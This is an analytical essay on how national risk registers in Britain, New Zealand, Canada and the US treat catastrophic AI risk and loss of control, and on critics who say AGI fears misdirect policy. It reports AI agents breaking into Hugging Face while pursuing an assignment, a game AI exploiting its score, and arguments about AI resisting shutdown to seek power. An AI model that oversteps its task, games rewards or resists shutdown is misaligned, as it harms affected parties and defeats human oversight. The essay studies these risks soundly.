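Britain's register is the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, the responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario" and estimates the chance that it will happen at least once within a set period. According to the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the period is five years for accidents and natural hazards but two for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because these threats can change much faster.

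Officials score impact separately, across seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and disruption of essential services. The table shows both scales, with examples of impact from the UK government's *National Risk Register 2023* (2023). A risk can score high on one scale and low on the other.

| Score | Likelihood: chance within the period | Impact: deaths | Impact: economic cost |
|---|---|---|---|
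| 1 | Below 0.2% | 1–8 | Millions of pounds |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 9–40 | Tens of millions |
| 3 | 1–5% | 41–200 | Hundreds of millions |
| 4 | 5–25% | 201–1,000 | Billions |
| 5 | Above 25% | More than 1,000 | Tens of billions |

Each step in likelihood or deaths is roughly five times the one before, so officials can show a train crash and a pandemic on the same chart. But the impact scale stops at 5, so human extinction would get the same score for deaths as an accident that killed 1,001 people. If the scale continued, with each step meaning five times as many deaths, the death of everyone in Britain would score 11.

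### A 5% chance of catastrophe by 2050

Suppose an official thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe in the 24 years to 2050. The 5% figure is only an example, though about a quarter of IST's respondents chose at least 10%. If the risk is the same every year, the annual chance p satisfies (1 − p)^24 = 0.95, so p is about 0.2%. The chance over five years is 1 − 0.95^(5/24), or about 1.1%.

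The next table converts this belief and some others into British likelihood scores. The last row uses the IST respondents' median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years.

| Belief | Chance per year | Within five years | Within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% by 2050 | 0.04% | 0.21% (score 2) | 0.08% (score 1) |
| 5% by 2050 | 0.2% | 1.1% (score 3) | 0.4% (score 2) |
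| 10% by 2050 | 0.4% | 2.2% (score 3) | 0.9% (score 2) |
| 33% within ten years | 3.9% | 18% (score 4) | 7.7% (score 4) |

The official's 5% would score 3 for likelihood if the catastrophe began as an accident, but only 2 if terrorists started it, because likelihood would then be assessed over a shorter period. With an impact score of 5, the accident would be one likelihood step below a new pandemic, which the register puts at 5–25%. Using the IST median, loss of control would have the same likelihood score as the pandemic, though not every loss of control would do as much harm. On these numbers, AI would be among the most serious risks to Britain, so low probability alone can't justify leaving it off the chart.

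But the assumption that the risk is the same every year is doubtful. The five-year period for the 2026 register ends in mid-2031, and the median IST respondent expects AGI in 2032. An official who agreed with that date, and thought the danger would begin only with AGI, could honestly put the risk for that period at almost zero.

A short assessment period can be reasonable because the government updates its register. A danger that began in 2032 could enter a later edition and still leave a few years to prepare. That may be long enough to stockpile medicine, but it is probably too short to negotiate an international treaty or work out how to control machines more capable than people.

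The "reasonable worst case" rule could also hide the most extreme outcomes. Officials discount highly unlikely versions of a risk and plan for the worst plausible one. If most of the official's 5% consisted of severe cyberattacks and very little was extinction, the department would write up the cyberattacks. This works quite well for floods, since a plan for a very bad flood also helps in a worse one. But a plan to restore electricity after a cyberattack might fail against an AI system that kept attacking while engineers made repairs.

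Rules about evidence may be a bigger obstacle than rules about probability. The Covid-19 inquiry has published earlier guidance for the classified assessment, in which the UK government (2024) generally asked for evidence that an event had at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in the next year. The official's 5% would meet that threshold about 200 times over. But officials could also set a risk aside because they had too little evidence to assess it, or because a likelier risk would have similar consequences. They were supposed to base their scenarios on material such as intelligence reports, datasets and historical precedent, and there are no past cases of AGI to draw on.

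### AI as a "chronic" risk

The government does not score AI itself this way because it classes AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The 2023 register's examples of possible harms from AI were more misinformation and, if Britain handled AI badly, a less competitive economy.

The UK government now covers long-term risks in a separate publication, the *Chronic Risks Analysis* of July 2025. Its AI entry discusses biased decisions, job losses, fraud, cyberattacks, a possible arms race and the use of frontier AI to design biological weapons. It mentions that AI could outpace safety measures, but it doesn't name loss of control. It also gives no likelihoods. Officials judged that probabilities worked less well for long-term, systemic problems, so they held futures workshops instead. The analysis advises readers who want to run their own workshops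 to avoid an overly utopian or dystopian focus. This is sensible for most of the 26 risks, but it could discourage participants from raising extinction.

Chronic risks can still affect the main register indirectly, because departments must show how AI would change the sudden emergencies they are responsible for, such as by making cyberattacks faster and easier to launch. The Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026) similarly describes AI's longer-term dangers as risks to the economy, jobs and social trust. The government released the new register on 14 July 2026, two days before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in.

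"Chronic" describes slow job losses well, but a loss of control over AI could happen within days. The label matters because the government mostly handles chronic risks through policy changes and sudden ones through emergency plans.

The public risk register that British hospitals, businesses and local emergency planners use does not include loss of control of AI. However, Dan Jarvis, then a Cabinet Office minister, told Parliament in February 2026 that the science department keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios. The department does not appear to have published its scores.

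### New Zealand and Canada

In August 2025, New Zealand's government published a draft briefing on the country's long-term resilience to hazards. Boyd and Wilson (2025), who research catastrophic risk, praised the draft for favouring prevention over repeated rebuilding, but objected that it concentrated on familiar natural hazards and left out global catastrophes such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics and failures of advanced AI.

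A UN report warns that disaster planners fail to account for events that happen only once in 100 or even 1,000 years. An AI catastrophe with a 5% chance of happening by 2050 has a yearly chance of about one in 470, which falls within that range.

Boyd and Wilson discuss AI only briefly. They include its spread among 14 global stresses, alongside others such as economic inequality and toxic pollution. They suggest it could cause infrastructure to fail abruptly, take decisions away from people or entrench surveillance, and they recommend human oversight and "kill switches" for critical systems. They give no separate probability for AI, so a minister couldn't use the list to decide how much of a budget to spend on AI risk.

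Almost any global catastrophe would interrupt New Zealand's trade, and without imported fuel farmers couldn't run their machinery. A fuel reserve would therefore help after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or an AI disaster abroad. British planners use the same reasoning when they prepare for consequences that many emergencies share. A government that is sceptical about AGI can prepare for some of its effects in this way, but these preparations would not protect people from an AI system that sets out to kill everyone.

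Canada's equivalent of a register, the National Risk Profile, relies heavily on experience. Public Safety Canada's *National Risk Profile Methodology* describes sessions in which governments, Indigenous organisations, companies and academics contribute evidence about disasters and assess scenarios. The first edition, in 2023, concentrated on earthquakes, wildfires and floods, all of which Canadians have plenty of experience with. No community can give evidence from experience about a superintelligence escaping human control.

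### The American assessment of 2024

The United States has tried to assess catastrophes that no country has experienced. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022, which defines catastrophic and existential risk in the US Code, requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment. The Act passed with support from both parties, according to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke 2024). The assessment is to include expert estimates of risk over the next 30 years, six times the longest period in Britain's register.

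The department gave the work to a research centre run by RAND, a non-profit research organisation, and published the result in late October 2024. RAND (2024) examined AI, asteroid and comet impacts, sudden and severe climate change, nuclear war, severe pandemics and supervolcanoes. It found that the overall risk had risen in recent years and would probably keep rising over the coming decade.

The chapter on AI considers whether AI could contribute to nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage, disrupt the systems that societies depend on, or cause "global human disempowerment", which is close to a permanent loss of control. Few governments have commissioned a public document that treats such disempowerment as a risk to assess alongside asteroids.

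The Act also requires officials to write a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe and to test it in an exercise. Such planning suits disasters that leave a functioning government behind. Donald Trump took office less than three months after the assessment came out, and his AI Action Plan doesn't discuss extinction. Congress's next step on AGI was the Pentagon committee it ordered in 2025.

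The Act calls for a new assessment only every ten years, so the next is due around 2033, which may be after AGI arrives. Ten years is a reasonable interval for supervolcanoes, but AI changes too quickly for it. RAND's researchers finished their chapter on AI before the agents of 2026 existed.

### What policy-makers said in interviews

For *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, Nathan and Hyams (2021) interviewed 16 people who worked on the governance of AI or biotechnology. Some were civil servants working for the British government, the US Congress, the United Nations or the European Commission, and others came from companies and non-profits. The interviews took place from late 2019 through 2020, lasted 30 to 80 minutes, and covered dangers over the next 50 to 100 years, the quality of current governance and the obstacles to improving it.

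The researchers then coded the transcripts and grouped the codes into four themes, which they called scepticism, realism, influence, and governance outside government. They found participants through trusted contacts and asked for further introductions, so their interviews, like Evjen's, can't show how common any view is.

The interviewees were very sceptical of existing arrangements. One who had written AI policy was unsure what the response would be to a big international crisis involving AI. In early 2020 a UN official said of pandemics that "if a crisis hits tomorrow, it's too late". Several thought that governments would improve only after a disaster. In late 2019, months before the Covid-19 pandemic, a senior government adviser compared pandemic planning to American security before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and predicted that something would have to happen before the need became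 obvious.

Nathan and Hyams used "realism" to mean an awareness of how power and bureaucracy limit what anyone can do. Interviewees mentioned rivalry between states, competition for budgets and turf battles within governments. Some therefore distrusted grand plans and preferred to work on problems they could fix soon. When asked about future technological threats, one interviewee in British research policy turned to the lessons of Covid-19 for cutting red tape. This focus on practical problems makes officials effective, but it can also divert a discussion of AGI into one about procurement.

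Yet many believed that one well-placed person could make a difference. One interviewee had persuaded a senior congressional aide to take a catastrophic risk seriously and helped the aide change a few words in a directive, which sent significant funding to ethics research. According to the interviewee, the member of Congress neither cared about the issue nor understood it, which is less encouraging for democratic oversight. Others put more hope in scientists, funders, investors and professional standards than in governments.

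Covid-19 only partly supports the claim that governments wait for disasters before acting. Britain has since run its largest ever pandemic exercise, which fits the adviser's prediction. But a pandemic had been on its register for years before 2020, so officials had already recognised the danger. They had based their worst case on influenza and were still badly prepared when a coronavirus came. Adding loss of control of AI to a register would not guarantee a good plan for it.

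Shocks that fall short of disaster can also prompt governments to act. European legislators added rules for general-purpose AI after ChatGPT was released, and American senators cited the hacking incidents of 2026 when they asked for talks with China. If AI keeps producing alarming but survivable incidents, governments could learn from them in the usual way. But the first really serious loss of control might leave them no chance to learn from it.

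### Why governments plan badly

Politicians serve short terms, and voters can't easily see a disaster that didn't happen. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. Yet Boyd and Wilson cite a UN estimate that each dollar invested in resilience returns $15 on average. An epidemiologist told Nathan and Hyams that public health agencies struggle to get steady funding because budget-holders regard emergencies as unpredictable exceptions.

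Elections can't fully explain short-term thinking, because interviewees described similar habits among international civil servants, who don't stand for election. One said that UN agencies respond to their mandates, the 24-hour news cycle and rivals who might get a bigger budget. Another thought legislators had no time, and compared them to "single parents with three jobs". The electoral explanation also fits AGI less well than climate change, because if AGI arrives in 2032, most of today's voters will be alive and some of today's politicians will still be in office.

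Economists would call protection from a global catastrophe a global public good, because every country benefits whether or not it paid. Britain has less than 1% of the world's people, so less than 1% of the lives saved by a measure that protected everyone equally would be British. One interviewee feared that strict rules in a single country would send companies elsewhere. Another said that a government with scarce medical supplies would have to serve its own citizens first.

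This explains why countries spend less than would be best for the world, but not why they spend so little to protect themselves. Suppose a British programme reduced the chance that everyone in the country would die by 1 in 10,000. It would save 6,900 British lives on average. At about £2 million each, roughly the value the government uses when deciding whether to make a road safer, that would be worth almost £14 billion. By comparison, the funding that Burnham's Budget topped up now totals £700 million and also has to cover cyber defence. Nobody knows whether any programme could reduce the risk by that much, but even officials who cared only about people now living in Britain could think it worth finding out.

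Poor intuition for rare events may be another cause. People often judge probability by counting how often something has happened, which always gives zero for human extinction. Nathan and Hyams also cite research in which the public didn't regard extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that some people survive. Specialists can make mistakes with small probabilities too. The older British guidance, written for people who assess rare events, gives 1 in 100,000 as "0.00001%", which is 1 in 10 million, though this is probably just a typing error.

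Nathan and Hyams's interviewees didn't identify psychology as an obstacle, though people often fail to notice their own biases. Nuclear safety is a stronger counterexample, because Britain's register has long included a civil nuclear accident with a likelihood below 0.2%, and engineers and emergency services prepare for it in detail. Officials can evidently plan for a very rare event when specialists can describe how it would happen and someone is legally required to deal with it.

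Governments also lack expertise in AI, and IST's respondents and the vacancies in the Pentagon's office for responsible AI are good evidence of this. More expertise would help governments make better plans once they had decided to make them, but it may not lead them to decide. Britain has probably the most expert government institute in the field, yet its public register still treats AI as a chronic risk. Nathan and Hyams likewise point to officials who accepted climate science for years without acting decisively. Interviewees in the earlier study complained that policy-makers defer too much to technical experts, who may have no particular skill in policy.

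### Testing the remedies

Several countries have appointed commissioners to represent future generations. Israel's parliament created such a post in 2001, with powers to demand information and comment on bills, but let it lapse after one term. Hungary's commissioner began work in 2008 and lost independent status a few years later, when the government merged the office with the general ombudsman's. The Welsh commissioner, in place since 2016, can make recommendations that public bodies must answer, but can't overrule those bodies. Three cases are too few to prove much, but such commissioners seem vulnerable to the politicians whose short-term thinking they are meant to restrain.

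None of Nathan and Hyams's interviewees raised the idea of offices to represent future generations unprompted. The researchers wondered why people in government seemed reluctant to propose reforms of their own institutions, and argued that anyone who recommends such a representative must explain how the representative would overcome powerful opposing interests. A commissioner for future generations would also address only part of the problem with AGI, because it threatens current voters as well.

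Boyd and Wilson's proposal is a better fit. They want New Zealand to consider appointing a parliamentary commissioner for catastrophic risk, or a chief risk officer, to hold the government to account. This person could publish an estimate of the chance of losing control of AI and ask each year what the responsible ministry had done about the risk. The estimate would be rough, but ministers who disagreed with it would have to explain why. The office would still depend on parliament's goodwill, and a commissioner who was publicly wrong about AI would be easy to attack.

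Changing the register itself would be easier. Behr's *Is the UK Prepared for a Major Threat?* reports that a House of Lords committee doubted Britain's long-term risk planning. Under the older guidance, officials assessed whether a risk was credible within two years. The 2023 register looks five years ahead for accidents and natural hazards, so officials are willing to lengthen the period. They could add an estimate to 2050 for the few risks that may grow quickly, and extend the impact scale beyond 1,000 deaths. They could also write an emergency scenario for loss of control of AI and keep the chronic-risk entry for jobs and disinformation.

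Planners can run a scenario exercise without agreeing on how likely the scenario is. Norway's scenarios assume that superintelligence exists in 2030, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a Canadian think tank, has held a workshop on national security scenarios for AI. An exercise can reveal that two ministries each expect the other to order a shutdown, which a risk score from 1 to 5 would not show. But it may lead to no changes unless someone has the authority and money to fix the problems it reveals.

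Careful wording may help start such work. One interviewee said that talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as closer to concepts they already use. Another hoped to be able to tell a four-star general about existential risk without seeming like "a doomsday prepper". Softer wording probably leads to more meetings, but it also makes it easier for a finance ministry to conclude that the existing plan for power cuts is enough.

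## The objection that fear of AGI misdirects governments

Governments have done little to prepare for AGI, but some scholars think even this limited concern misdirects them. They object that AGI is too confused an idea to guide policy, that talk of catastrophe distracts from the harms AI already causes, or that the case for an existential threat is too weak to justify the attention it gets. A government could accept one of these objections and reject the others.

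### Is AGI too vague to regulate?

Milton Mueller, a professor of public policy at Georgia Tech, published *Artificial General Intelligence: The illusion that distorts and distracts digital governance* in the Journal of Cyber Policy in 2025. According to Georgia Tech's summary, he says that computer scientists disagree about whether AGI would match or surpass human intelligence, and about what human intelligence is. He also denies that AI acts autonomously, because people always give it a goal. In a boat-racing video game, an AI learned to circle the course because that scored more points than winning the race. Mueller regards this as a scoring fault that programmers can fix. He adds that a data centre couldn't take over the world, since it would need robots to act for it and people to keep it running.

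Mueller therefore wants separate policies for separate uses. Copyright law can deal with companies that copy data to train AI, and the US Food and Drug Administration can oversee AI in medicine.

Mueller is right that the term "AGI" is confused, and some of the practitioners in IST's survey rejected it. *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* (Salvaggio, 2026) disputes a *Nature* commentary that declared AGI had already arrived in language models. If the commentary is correct, a ban on AGI would outlaw ordinary chatbots. Sanders and Casar's bill comes close to doing that, which supports Mueller's worry about sweeping rules.

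But a law can deal with dangerous AI without mentioning AGI, as the EU and California do by using computing thresholds. Sectoral rules also leave gaps. A drug regulator can check medical software, but it wouldn't normally test whether a general chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, and no sector's regulator is responsible for an AI agent that escapes an AI laboratory's test environment.

The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI agents has weakened Mueller's claim that programmers can simply correct a misbehaving machine. The agents were pursuing an assignment people had given them, as he would expect, but they had done the damage before anyone corrected them. His point about robots and power supplies has held up better and is a good reason to doubt that AI could soon take over permanently. But an AI system could do a lot of harm before it was able to do that.

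Tech Policy Press's *Most researchers do not believe AGI is imminent* makes the related complaint that AGI distracts policy-makers from better-defined goals. It cites a poll in which 77% of AI researchers preferred designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit to "the direct pursuit of AGI". The poll is weak support for the complaint, because researchers who feared AGI would have given the same answer.

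### Catastrophe and the harms of today

Bareis and colleagues object more to the stories people tell with the term than to the term itself. In September 2024 they searched two databases of academic journals for work on AI and existential risk, found 233 entries, and kept 81 after removing duplicates and papers that didn't fit. Almost none of the 81 discussed what an out-of-control AI would depend on, such as chips, money, data centres and political support. Many defined AI by comparison with people, and some assumed it would become conscious.

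They argue that these stories matter because politicians and the public have limited attention, so attending to one future means neglecting another or a present problem. They borrow the phrase "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with "the actual agonies of the present", and conclude that many AI catastrophes are wishful worries. The problems they say are neglected include the power of large technology companies and the use of AI to police vulnerable people.

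Bareis and colleagues also warn that numerical forecasts give an "aura of perceived objectivity" to guesses. The misreported median in IST's press release is a good example.

Their evidence that catastrophe stories have locked in political choices is weaker. They cite von der Leyen's speech about extinction and SB 1047, a Californian bill. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, so it can't have locked in much, although California did pass the milder SB 53 a year later. They also write that Peter Thiel, Marc Andreessen and JD Vance helped move existential risk to the centre of American policy-making. This is hard to reconcile with the fact that Trump revoked Biden's order and issued an AI Action Plan that doesn't discuss extinction.

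Their review covers only journals in the two databases, as they acknowledge, and they suspect that critics of existential risk publish elsewhere. Many people who worry about the risk also publish elsewhere, since much technical research on AI safety appears as conference papers and preprints. Weak journal articles therefore don't show that the best arguments are weak.

The advocacy group AlgorithmWatch makes a more moderate version of the complaint. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously, but think that people who call AI either a saviour or an existential threat avoid the question of who is responsible for it.

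### Experiments on distraction

If talk of extinction distracts people, reading about it should make them less concerned about present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated AI's capabilities, how likely various outcomes were, and how much those outcomes would matter.

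The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating. A positive number in the last three rows means participants took present harms more seriously after reading about extinction.

| What participants rated | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
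| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of comparisons. Without the correction, three or four of their 69 preregistered hypotheses would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

Only the fall of 0.42 in Study 2 fits the distraction claim. That fall was not quite statistically significant after the correction, and the larger third study found a small rise instead. Participants in every group also considered immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

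The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the experiments to show that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion is too strong, because a participant can rate ten dangers as serious without choosing among them, but a minister who spends a day on superintelligence can't spend that day on biased hiring software. The experiments also measured what members of the public thought just after reading a few headlines, not what officials do after years of hearing warnings.

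What governments have done is better evidence, but it is mixed. Britain's AI Security Institute dropped its work on bias, and the EU delayed its rules on AI in hiring and credit but not its duties on systemic risk. Both decisions are what we would expect if fear of AGI distracted governments from present harms. However, far more companies use AI to hire people than train frontier models, so the EU may have delayed the hiring rules simply because so many businesses wanted it to. In Canada, the bill that followed months of testimony about extinction dealt with chatbots and children's use of social media. Most of these governments have probably neglected present harms more because they want economic growth than because they fear extinction. British ministers meet the AI industry far more often than they meet people who warn about extinction.

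Some campaigners who fear extinction now prefer to talk about other harms from AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the least effective theme for mobilising every demographic group. Messages about jobs and children worked best. Trippenbach and colleagues want to use public anger about these harms to win rules that would also reduce the extreme risks. If other campaigners follow this advice, their concern about extinction will lead them to draw more attention to present harms.

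### Why only 3% named existential risk

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers by a team at University College London (UCL). Of the 3,718 who wrote an answer to the question "What one thing most worries you about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use, 10% for misuse, 9% for misinformation and 7% for jobs. Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

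O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that policy-makers should work on harms that already concern the public "rather than speculating on future potential risks". But a person's greatest worry isn't necessarily what she thinks is most dangerous. Suppose a researcher is certain that AI will spread fake news and thinks there is a 5% chance it will kill everyone. Asked for her greatest worry, she may well say fake news, because she sees it every day. She would be among the 97%, even though she puts the risk of extinction far higher than any government would accept from a nuclear power station. Another researcher might put the chance at one in a million and still name extinction because nothing else frightens him as much.

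*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found this kind of gap. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24 risks when experts chose their top concerns, but twentieth when specialists rated the severity of each risk.

The 3% also depends on how the UCL team sorted the answers. The team counted worries about "alignment and control" (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) separately from existential risk (3.4% before rounding). The three categories add up to at most 8.4%, because one answer could count in several of them. The malicious use category might also include worries about engineered pandemics. Karanam, who sorted most of the answers, writes in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that few people who mentioned misuse described a specific case.

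Researchers sound more worried when they have to give a probability. In the large 2023 AI Impacts survey that Bengio cites, the typical researcher put the chance of extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, or at 10% in one version of the question. AI Impacts' *FAQ* also criticises UCL's methods. The UCL team reports a response rate of 7.6%, but that includes everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 people whose answers they analysed were about 4% of those invited, compared with 15% in AI Impacts' survey.

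The 5% figure is also open to question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association of AI researchers, refused to take part because he thought many questions assumed an existential-risk perspective. AI Impacts replies that respondents who had hardly thought about smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5%, so activists can't have produced the result. But if people who have barely considered a question give the same number as everyone else, some of them may just mean that they think the outcome is unlikely but aren't sure.

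### The argument that AI will seek power

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks the existential threat needs better arguments, however many researchers believe in it. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) examines a broader version of Bengio's argument about self-preservation, in which AI systems with many different goals would all seek power.

Thorstad replies that an agent can find something useful without being willing to do anything to get it. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. He argues that to show AI threatens humanity, one must show that many AI systems would want power so much that they would permanently disempower everyone to get it.

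Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove something like this with a mathematical theorem. They imagine an agent that can either shut down, which leads to a single state, or carry on, which leads to several others. If there are nine others, and each of the ten states is equally likely to be the one the agent values most, the agent will prefer to shut down only one time in ten. In this sense, the agent would prefer to stay switched on under most possible sets of values.

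Thorstad answers by imagining that the shutdown state is replaced with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, such as counting different numbers of sheep. By the same reasoning, most agents would then choose to count sheep forever, and the danger would be easy to remove. If this seems absurd, it is because developers don't pick an AI's values at random, which also makes counting possible values a poor guide to real systems.

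Thorstad also doubts that a capable AI would misread its instructions disastrously. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours for research in order to cure cancer quickly, and it refused on moral grounds. The refusal shows that the model could recognise the right answer, but it is much weaker evidence about what an agent will do midway through a long task, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed. Still, cheating on an assignment is very far from trying to disempower humanity, so his main distinction holds.

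He concludes that the "unprecedented level of international concern" about existential risk should rest on an equally strong argument. He doesn't claim that there is no risk, only that the leading arguments fail to establish one. Most government measures, however, don't depend on AI seeking power. Terrorists could misuse a completely obedient AI, so DNA screening and tests for dangerous capabilities make sense even if he is right about power-seeking. His criticism matters most for proposals to ban superintelligence.

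### Cheap preparation and costly bans

Governments don't usually wait for proof before they prepare for a disaster. *Big bang, low bar* (Price 2024) argues that the worse a possible failure is, the less likely it has to be to be safely ignored. Emergency rooms treat many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. By this reasoning, people who want to dismiss an existential risk bear most of the burden of proof. Price suggests commercial aviation's rate of about one serious accident per ten million flights as a very rough upper limit on the risk society should accept from AI that could threaten the human species.

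By this reasoning, anyone could justify any demand by describing a large enough disaster, however improbable. Price replies that the probabilities experts give for AI are far from tiny. His reply depends on estimates like the 5%, but even if that figure were fifty times too high, the chance would still be one in 1,000.

This is a strong case for cheap measures, especially those that also help with present problems. If companies must report incidents, regulators will hear about chatbots that harm children as well as agents that escape. Independent testing and legal protection for whistleblowers would also help with both kinds of problem, and would meet Müller and Spielkamp's demand for accountability. But some measures help with only one kind. An audit for racial bias won't stop a model from copying itself, so a regulator with 36 evaluators still has to choose which problems they work on.

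*Red teaming existential risk from AI* asks whether governments should "halt progress or divert public energy" because of risks they can't quantify accurately. Diverting public energy could mean a scenario exercise that takes a few officials a few days, whereas halting progress could delay new medicines for everyone.

Suppose advanced AI would soon prevent 1% of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. A one-year pause would then result in 600,000 more deaths. To save as many of the 8.3 billion people now alive, on average, it would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about 1 in 14,000. If the risk is anywhere near 5%, a pause that works would only have to remove a small part of it. But a pause could also increase the risk, for example if only the more careful developers obeyed it and a reckless one took the lead. Officials can justify an exercise without a precise estimate,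 because it is very unlikely to make extinction more likely. Before they impose a pause, they need good reason to think it would reduce the risk at all, and Price's principle doesn't provide one.

A government that is unsure about a pause can still do the inexpensive work that would make one possible, such as drafting the legal powers and finding ways to check whether other countries are complying. The legal powers need limits, because a minister could use them to switch off a model that is embarrassing to the government rather than dangerous.
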